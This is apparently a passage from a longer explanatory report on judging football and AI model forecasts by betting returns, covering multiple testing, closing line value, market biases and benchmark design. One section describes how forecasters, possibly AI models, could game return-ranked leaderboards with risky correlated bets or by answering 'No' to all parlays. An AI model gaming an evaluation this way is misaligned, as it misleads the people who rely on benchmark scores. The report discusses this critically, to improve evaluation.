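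| Odds | Simulated bets | Different matches (estimate) | Bets won | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01–1.30 | 1,725 | 4 | 100.0% | +23.7% |
| 1.31–1.60 | 4,602 | 10 | 71.8% | −4.8% |
| 1.61–2.20 | 33,641 | 73 | 38.1% | −24.5% |
| 2.21–3.50 | 76,017 | 164 | 38.4% | +30.4% |
| 3.51–10.00 | 73,144 | 158 | 22.7% | −0.9% |

The perfect record in the top row comes from about four matches. Pál and Bíró conclude from the +30.4% return that the Veto model is good at finding underpriced results at odds of 2.21 to 3.50. But the model lost 24.5% in the range just below, where its bets should have won more often and did not. It is hard to see why a forecasting method would do so much better at odds of 2.30 than at 2.10.

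With equal stakes, a return of 30% on 164 matches would be nearly three standard errors above zero. Kelly stakes are unequal, so the true standard error is larger. The 30% return is also the best of the larger rows within the best of 30 strategies, so the higher threshold applies. With equal stakes, the Veto model's picks would have lost about 2.3%, because only 41.7% of them were right, at average winning odds of 2.34.

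The simulation also assumed the best price from any bookmaker, which Pál and Bíró say probably overstates the returns. They present the lack of bankruptcies as a sign of stability, but Kelly stakes are always less than the whole bankroll, so complete bankruptcy is almost impossible. A convincing test would run this one strategy, unchanged, on a later season.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Anyone who scores AI forecasts by return faces the same problem. They can back the most likely result or only value bets, use flat or Kelly stakes, and take opening, closing or best odds. These choices alone give 12 scores for the same forecasts. A scorer who looks at all 12 and publishes the most striking has run 12 tests, but can keep it to one by writing down which score they will use before the first match.

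Ding and colleagues released the models' probabilities, stakes and odds so that others could apply different staking rules. This is useful for checking whether a ranking depends on the rule, but not for finding a profitable rule, because the results are already known.

If several comparisons are necessary, a correction can account for them. Schröder and colleagues use Holm's method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the p-value of the strongest result with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next strongest with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

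Choosing which matches to include is another way of trying many strategies. *A view from the Pinnacle* counts 23,418 simulated bets since 2019, which returned 3.5% when Pinnacle's closing odds implied 4.3%. The post singled out the seasons from 2023/24 onward, which gave the 1.9% return mentioned earlier, only after a graph showed that results had worsened after about 17,000 bets. Those seasons look bad partly because they were chosen to start where the bad run began. In the same post, the three English divisions below the Premier League returned 7.5% when 4.0% was expected.

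### Comparing the odds taken with the closing odds

Bettors can compare the odds they took with the closing odds, which is a faster check than waiting for thousands of results. Suppose a bettor backs a home win at 2.20, and the closing odds are 2.05 for the home win, 3.50 for the draw and 3.90 for the away win. With the bookmaker's margin removed, the closing odds give the home team a 47.4% chance. The bet's expected payback per unit staked is 0.4736 × 2.20 = 1.042, so its closing line value is 4.2%.

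*Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* explains why comparing a bettor's odds with closing odds takes fewer bets. At odds of about 2.00, the profit on a bet of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.00, because the bet either doubles the money or loses it. The closing line value of such bets has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. A standard deviation ten times smaller means a hundred times fewer bets are needed. Buchdahl suggests that a bettor with a 5% advantage might need several thousand results to rule out luck, but perhaps only 50 comparisons with closing odds. He wrote the article for a service that sells odds alerts and so has a reason to recommend the method, but the arithmetic is sound.

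The method works only if the closing odds are close to the true probabilities. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* tested part of this on all 2,132 matches of the 2012/13 season in six European leagues. Closing odds predicted results better than odds from a day earlier, both at Ladbrokes, a traditional British bookmaker, and at SBOBet, an Asian one that accepts large bets from well-informed customers. SBOBet's odds were more accurate, and Ladbrokes' odds tended to follow them, so the closing odds of a bookmaker like SBOBet are better for the comparison. Kaunitz and colleagues also found that the probabilities implied by bookmakers' average closing odds matched how often results happened.

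Beating the closing odds doesn't guarantee a profit. Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* tests this on 3,670 NBA basketball games from 2022 to 2025. Whelan sorted bookmakers' earlier odds into ten equal groups by how much they beat the closing odds. Five groups beat the closing odds on average, but only two of those made a profit. The best group made 11.4%, while the second-best beat the closing odds by 5% and made only 0.2%.

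The closing odds Whelan used included the bookmakers' margin, which cost the average bettor 4.5%. Bets at odds 5% better should return about 1.05 × 0.955 = 1.003 per unit staked, a profit of 0.3%, which is very close to what the second-best group earned. This supports using closing odds as a yardstick, as long as the margin is removed first, a step that much of the advice Whelan criticises leaves out.

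The closing odds can also be wrong for particular kinds of bets. Whelan notes that in college basketball, the easiest way to beat the closing odds is to back big outsiders early, but the closing odds on those teams are so poor that the bets still lose. Conversely, Buchdahl points out that a bettor with a new and better forecasting method may show no closing line value at first, because the odds do not yet reflect what the bettor knows, so only the results can show the advantage.

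Evidence from horse racing suggests that final odds can leave out information. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation* (2025) studied pool betting, where the winners share the money staked and nobody knows the final odds until betting closes. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen in the last five minutes gave higher returns. Late bettors were apparently well informed, but their bets had not moved the odds far enough. This may matter less in football, where bookmakers can change their odds at once.

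For AI models, the comparison is possible only if the forecast came before the closing odds. The KellyBench bets were settled at closing odds, so their closing line value reflects only the bookmaker's margin, however good the model's forecasts were. LLM-SoccerArena is better suited to the comparison because it collects forecasts when each stage opens, 24 hours before kickoff and 2 hours before. With odds from the same times, a researcher could check whether the market later moved towards a model's probabilities.

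## Can a poor forecaster earn a good return?

Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, found that a bettor can make a systematic profit with forecasts that are no more accurate than the bookmaker's odds. They used a theoretical argument, a simulation and betting odds from three sports. Enough profitable bets can therefore rule out luck without showing that the bettor's probabilities were better than the bookmaker's.

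### Choosing which prices to accept

A bookmaker has to offer a price on every result, while a bettor only has to find the prices that are too high. *Sports forecasting* (Wunderlich, 2022), a doctoral thesis that summarises the study, gives this difference as a central reason why inaccurate forecasts can make money.

Two forecasters can each profit by betting at the other's odds. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of winning and can't draw. Forecaster A gives the home team 45% and forecaster B gives it 65%. If A sets fair odds from its forecast, the home team's odds are 2.22, so B backs the home team and makes 11% on average. If B sets the odds, the away team's are 2.86, so A backs the away team and makes 43% on average. The bettor profits in both cases, although A's forecast is closer to the true probability. Wunderlich and Memmert call this kind of case the profitability paradox.

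The simulation generates a true probability for each event, a bookmaker's estimate that sets the odds, and a bettor's estimate. The researcher controls the size of the two errors and how strongly they are correlated, meaning how much the bettor and the bookmaker tend to be wrong in the same direction. In one set of runs, the bettor was only as accurate as the bookmaker but still made a profit in almost every run. The profit shrank as the errors became more correlated. It grew when both sides made larger errors, because a less accurate bookmaker offers more prices that are too high.

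With everything else equal, a more accurate bettor still earned more. But a profit alone didn't show that the bettor was more accurate than the bookmaker. Wunderlich and Memmert therefore conclude that returns are an adequate measure of profitability but not a valid measure of accuracy.

### A bad forecast that picks the right side

Hubáček and Šír (2020) explain in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that, to profit, a bettor who stakes the same amount on every value bet needs to know only whether the price is too high or too low, not by how much. In one of their examples, an outcome has a true probability of 60%, the bookmaker gives it 50% and the bettor gives it 90%. The bettor's estimate is three times as far from the truth as the bookmaker's, but a bet at odds of 2.00 still makes 20% on average.

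A bettor can't be that lucky every time, so we need an example with many matches. Suppose again that each team always has a 50% chance and there are no draws. The bookmaker gives the home team 45% in half the matches and 55% in the other half. The forecaster gives it 35%, 50% or 65%, each in a third of the matches, and these errors have nothing to do with the bookmaker's. When the bookmaker says 45%, the forecaster's bets at fair odds are:

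| Forecaster's probability for the home team | Bet | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Away team at 1.82 | −9.1% |
| 50% | Home team at 2.22 | +11.1% |
| 65% | Home team at 2.22 | +11.1% |

When the bookmaker says 55%, the same thing happens with the teams swapped. The forecaster bets on the right side two times out of three and makes 4.4% on average. Yet the forecaster's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 12.2 percentage points, compared with 5 for the bookmaker.

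The forecaster's profit depends on how their errors relate to the bookmaker's. In every row of the next table, the forecaster gives 35%, 50% and 65% equally often, so the forecasts are equally inaccurate. In the first row, the forecaster's errors are all in the same direction as the bookmaker's, and in the last row they are all in the opposite direction.

| Forecaster's errors | Bets on the right side | Return at fair odds | Return with a 5% margin |
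|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the bookmaker's | 33% | −2.4% | −7.0% |
| Unrelated to the bookmaker's | 67% | +4.4% | −0.6% |
| Opposite to the bookmaker's | 100% | +11.1% | +5.8% |

A perfect forecaster, who always said 50%, would also make 11.1% at fair odds. More generally, Hubáček and Šír prove that if neither the forecaster nor the market is biased overall, a forecaster whose errors are always in the opposite direction to the market's earns as much with flat stakes as one whose probabilities are always right.

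The bookmaker's margin eliminates the profit from unrelated errors here, and real football odds are probably harder to beat than these. If the bookmaker were only 2 points off, the forecaster with unrelated errors would make 1.5% at fair odds and lose 4.6% with the margin. The correct 50% forecasts would also lead to no bets with the margin, because the remaining gap would be too small to cover it.

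AI models that look up the odds before forecasting probably share many of the market's errors, which puts them closer to the first row.

A long-run profit is evidence that a forecast includes information missing from the bookmaker's price, even if the forecast is less accurate on its own. If the forecaster's errors are unrelated to the bookmaker's, a mix of six parts bookmaker and one part forecaster has a typical error of 4.6 points, which is lower than the bookmaker's alone. Pitcan's mixing test on Serie A found no such information in a goals model.

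### Training a model to disagree with the market

Hubáček and Šír propose training models to keep away from the market's probabilities. Ordinary training often minimises the squared gap between the forecast and the result. They subtract a second term:

training error = (forecast − result)² − γ × (forecast − market probability)²

γ sets how much training rewards the model for disagreeing with the market. With γ = 0, this is ordinary training. With γ = 0.4, if the evidence points to 55% and the market's probability is 50%, a forecast of 58.3% gives the lowest average training error, so the model exaggerates its disagreement. With γ = 1, the squared forecast cancels out of the formula, and nothing stops the forecasts from going to 0% or 100%.

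One test of this used NBA games, which have no draws. A neural network was trained on basic player statistics such as shots and passes, using only seasons before the one being predicted, and its predictions were used to bet on 9,093 games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. One staking rule bet the same amount on every value bet. The other, Sharpe staking, divided the money to maximize expected profit relative to its variability.

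| γ | Accuracy | Return, flat stakes | Return, Sharpe stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

Every version of the model was less accurate than picking the bookmakers' favourite, which was right in about 69% of games. Training the model to disagree with the bookmakers made it even less accurate but, up to a point, improved its return. This supports the theory, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could beat the NBA odds this way, because betting flat stakes, which the theoretical argument relies on, lost money at every setting.

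Hubáček and Šír call the profits from Sharpe stakes statistically significant, but their margins of error cover only the variation from training the model ten times on the same games, not the luck in the games themselves. With flat stakes at odds of 2.00, the standard error over 9,093 bets is about 1 percentage point, so a return of 1.7% would be less than two standard errors above zero. Sharpe staking favours safer bets and probably has a smaller standard error, but 1.7% is also the best return from several settings.

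Their simulation separates the effects of accuracy and correlation more clearly. Three simulated bettors all picked the winner about 70.1% of the time, and the odds had no margin. With Sharpe stakes, the bettor whose probabilities had a correlation of 0.85 with the bookmaker's made a profit of 11.2%. The bettor with a correlation of 0.90 made 6.1%, and the one with 0.95 lost 1.7%. The real NBA models had a correlation of 0.87 with the odds, or 0.95 if the odds were among their inputs.

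### Why the staking rule matters

The bettor who forecast a 90% chance for an outcome whose true chance was 60% makes 20% on average with flat stakes. If that bettor instead spreads all their money across the outcomes in proportion to the forecast, with 90% on this one, a win multiplies the money by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. In the long run, the money shrinks by about a quarter per bet. Under this rule, the growth rate of the money equals the forecaster's lead over the market on the log score, so a forecaster with a worse log score than the market eventually loses money.

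A forecaster who is only as accurate as the market can still grow their money by betting less of it. In another example from Hubáček and Šír, the true chance of an outcome is 50%, the market's estimate is 30% and the bettor's is 70%, so both are 20 points off. If the bettor spreads all their money across both outcomes in proportion to their forecast, it doesn't grow. If they spread only half and keep the rest, their money grows by about 9% per bet. A flat stake on the outcome the bettor favours makes an average profit of 67% of the stake.

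The stakes that Gu and colleagues derived from the Brier score fall between these cases. The return on them depends on how far a forecast is from the market's as well as how much more accurate it is, so a less accurate AI model can earn a higher return by disagreeing with the market more. The objection to judging forecasts by return is therefore strongest for flat stakes on value bets, and it doesn't apply to the growth of money spread across the outcomes in proportion to the forecast.

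### When the odds are biased

A bettor's return also depends on the kind of bet they prefer. Favourite–longshot bias is the tendency of bets on unlikely results to lose more on average than bets on favourites. Hegarty and Whelan found this bias in win-draw-win odds, where bets on the least likely tenth of results (an average chance of 14%) lost 17% and bets on the most likely tenth lost 2%. Two people who know nothing about football could therefore have returns 15 percentage points apart just because one bets on outsiders and the other on favourites. The bias also adds to the losses of cautious forecasters, such as Claude at the World Cup, who tend to find their value bets among draws and outsiders.

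Hegarty and Whelan found no such bias in the Asian handicap market for the same 84,230 matches. An Asian handicap deducts goals from the stronger team's score before the bet is settled. With a handicap of 1.5, a bet on the stronger team wins only if that team wins by at least two goals. With a handicap of 1, everyone gets their stake back if the stronger team wins by one goal. A handicap of 1.25 puts half the stake on a handicap of 1 and half on a handicap of 1.5, so after a one-goal win someone who backed the stronger team loses half the stake and gets the rest back.

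The deduction removes most of the extreme odds, but that isn't why the bias disappears. In the win-draw-win market, bets with an implied probability of about 26% lost 9.4% and those with about 48% lost 6.1%. Over the same range of probabilities in the handicap market, the less likely bets lost 3.5% and the more likely ones lost 4.1%.

One explanation for the bias is that some bettors enjoy risk and accept worse odds on outsiders. Hegarty and Whelan point out that handicap bets also differ in risk, yet the riskier ones don't lose more. The type of bookmaker may matter, since bookmakers that restrict successful customers dominate the win-draw-win market, while those that specialise in handicaps have low margins and let well-informed bettors move their odds.

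A scorer can reduce the problem by using handicap odds, or by comparing each forecaster's return with the average return on bets at similar odds. A loss of 10% on outsiders with a 14% chance would then count as 7 percentage points better than average.

The bias has to be estimated from a large sample, though. Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher's *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* examines 14 consecutive football seasons and finds that odds were inefficient in some seasons, but not persistently or systematically across leagues. Its simulations show that a single season can easily produce a statistically significant bias even if the odds are perfectly efficient. Correcting a World Cup leaderboard for the bias seen at that tournament would therefore partly be correcting for luck.

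Prediction markets have biases too. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million trades on Kalshi between March and May 2026, covering basketball, baseball and ice hockey but not football. Prices matched the frequency of the results well from four hours to 30 minutes before the market closed at the end of a game, but not in the last ten minutes. In those minutes, ice hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out, so a bettor who bought the other side would have won nearly every time.

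Moshrefi suggests that people who are about to lose pay too much for insurance, but acknowledges that other explanations fit the data as well. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because thousands of trades on one game share the same result. Prophet Arena also uses Kalshi prices, but its three-hour cutoff excludes this period.

Parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, were also overpriced. A parlay on three independent events priced at 50 cents each should cost 12.5 cents, but Kalshi parlays cost more than this calculation implies, and the gap grew with the number of events. In a benchmark that included parlays, a model could gain an advantage by answering "No" to all of them.

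Recorded odds are sometimes wrong. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), which corrects an earlier study of betting with Wikipedia data, found errors in a well-regarded public archive of tennis odds. A single error can make a break-even record look profitable. If 50 of 100 bets at odds of 2.00 win, the return is zero, but recording one winner's odds as 20.00 raises the return to 18%. The paper also warns that a model can seem profitable just because it bets at whichever bookmaker's odds are far above the average, which takes no forecasting ability. It recommends repeating many published studies that rely on betting returns.

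### Risky bets and first place

A leaderboard ranked by return gives forecasters another reason to make bad bets. Suppose ten bettors with no advantage each place 100 independent bets at fair odds, nine of them at odds of 2.00 and one at odds of 10.00. Everyone's expected return is zero, but the bettor at 10.00 has about a 30% chance of coming first, compared with about 8% for each of the others. That bettor also has about a one-in-three chance of coming last, but this doesn't matter if only first place brings a prize or publicity.

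In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in AI forecasting benchmarks. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. The winner also looked for predictions that few competitors shared.

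The problem is worse when one unknown affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts political events in 2025 without knowing who will win the 2024 US election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, but one who wants to top the ranking picks a winner and bases every answer on that guess, which gives about an even chance of an outstanding score. At a World Cup, the equivalent is to assume for the whole tournament either that favourites are overrated or that they are underrated.

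This can happen unintentionally. If a benchmark tests many models with different habits, the model whose habits happen to suit the test period ranks first, and its score overstates its ability. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI models use such strategies, since their answers are often inconsistent with one another.

They suggest reporting returns adjusted for risk. In the example with ten bettors, dividing each return by its standard deviation would remove most of the advantage of betting at odds of 10.00. They also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The bettor at 10.00 has a 30% chance of winning one test but less than a 3% chance of winning three in a row. For football, the periods could be different seasons, as long as forecasters make new forecasts for each one.

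### Decisions at a price

These objections apply to using returns to measure how good the probabilities are. For someone deciding whether to bet at a certain price, the return is what matters.

A forecaster who repeated the market's implied probabilities would have had the best Brier score in the study by Ding and colleagues, ahead of all four AI models. But a bettor whose probabilities equal the market's never finds a value bet, and Hubáček and Šír use this case to show that accuracy is not enough to earn a good return.

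Paleka and colleagues reach a similar view on testing AI forecasters. A model that can look up the market's forecasts may match them without any forecasting ability of its own. They suggest openly giving models past market data and measuring how much better the models do than the market. They also recommend reporting profits for systems that do well on the usual scores, ideally from live betting on prediction markets. Returns aren't the only way to detect copying, though. Subtracting the market's Brier or log score from the model's also works, because the difference is zero for a model that copies the market.

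Returns have an advantage over average scores when a forecaster is good at only some matches. Suppose a forecaster knows promoted clubs well and is 0.05 ahead of the market on the log score in the tenth of matches that involve them, but 0.02 behind in the rest. Over all matches, the forecaster averages 0.013 behind the market. A bettor who knows where their strength lies can bet only on the matches with promoted clubs, so their return reflects their skill at those matches and their ability to select them.

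Judging football forecasts by their economic value is an old idea. In *The value of statistical forecasts in the UK association football betting market*, Dixon and Pope (2004) compared a statistical model's predictions of match results and exact scores with different bookmakers' odds from 1993 to 1996. They also looked for arbitrage, where bets with several bookmakers guarantee a profit. Their results suggested the market was inefficient.

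Forrest and colleagues found that odds became better forecasts in the years around 2000, so the same probabilities could have made money in 1995 and lost it later. A profit from before that change is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do now. A bettor's return depends as much on the quality of the bookmaker's forecasts as on the bettor's own, so returns from different decades, leagues or bookmakers can't be used to rank forecasters.
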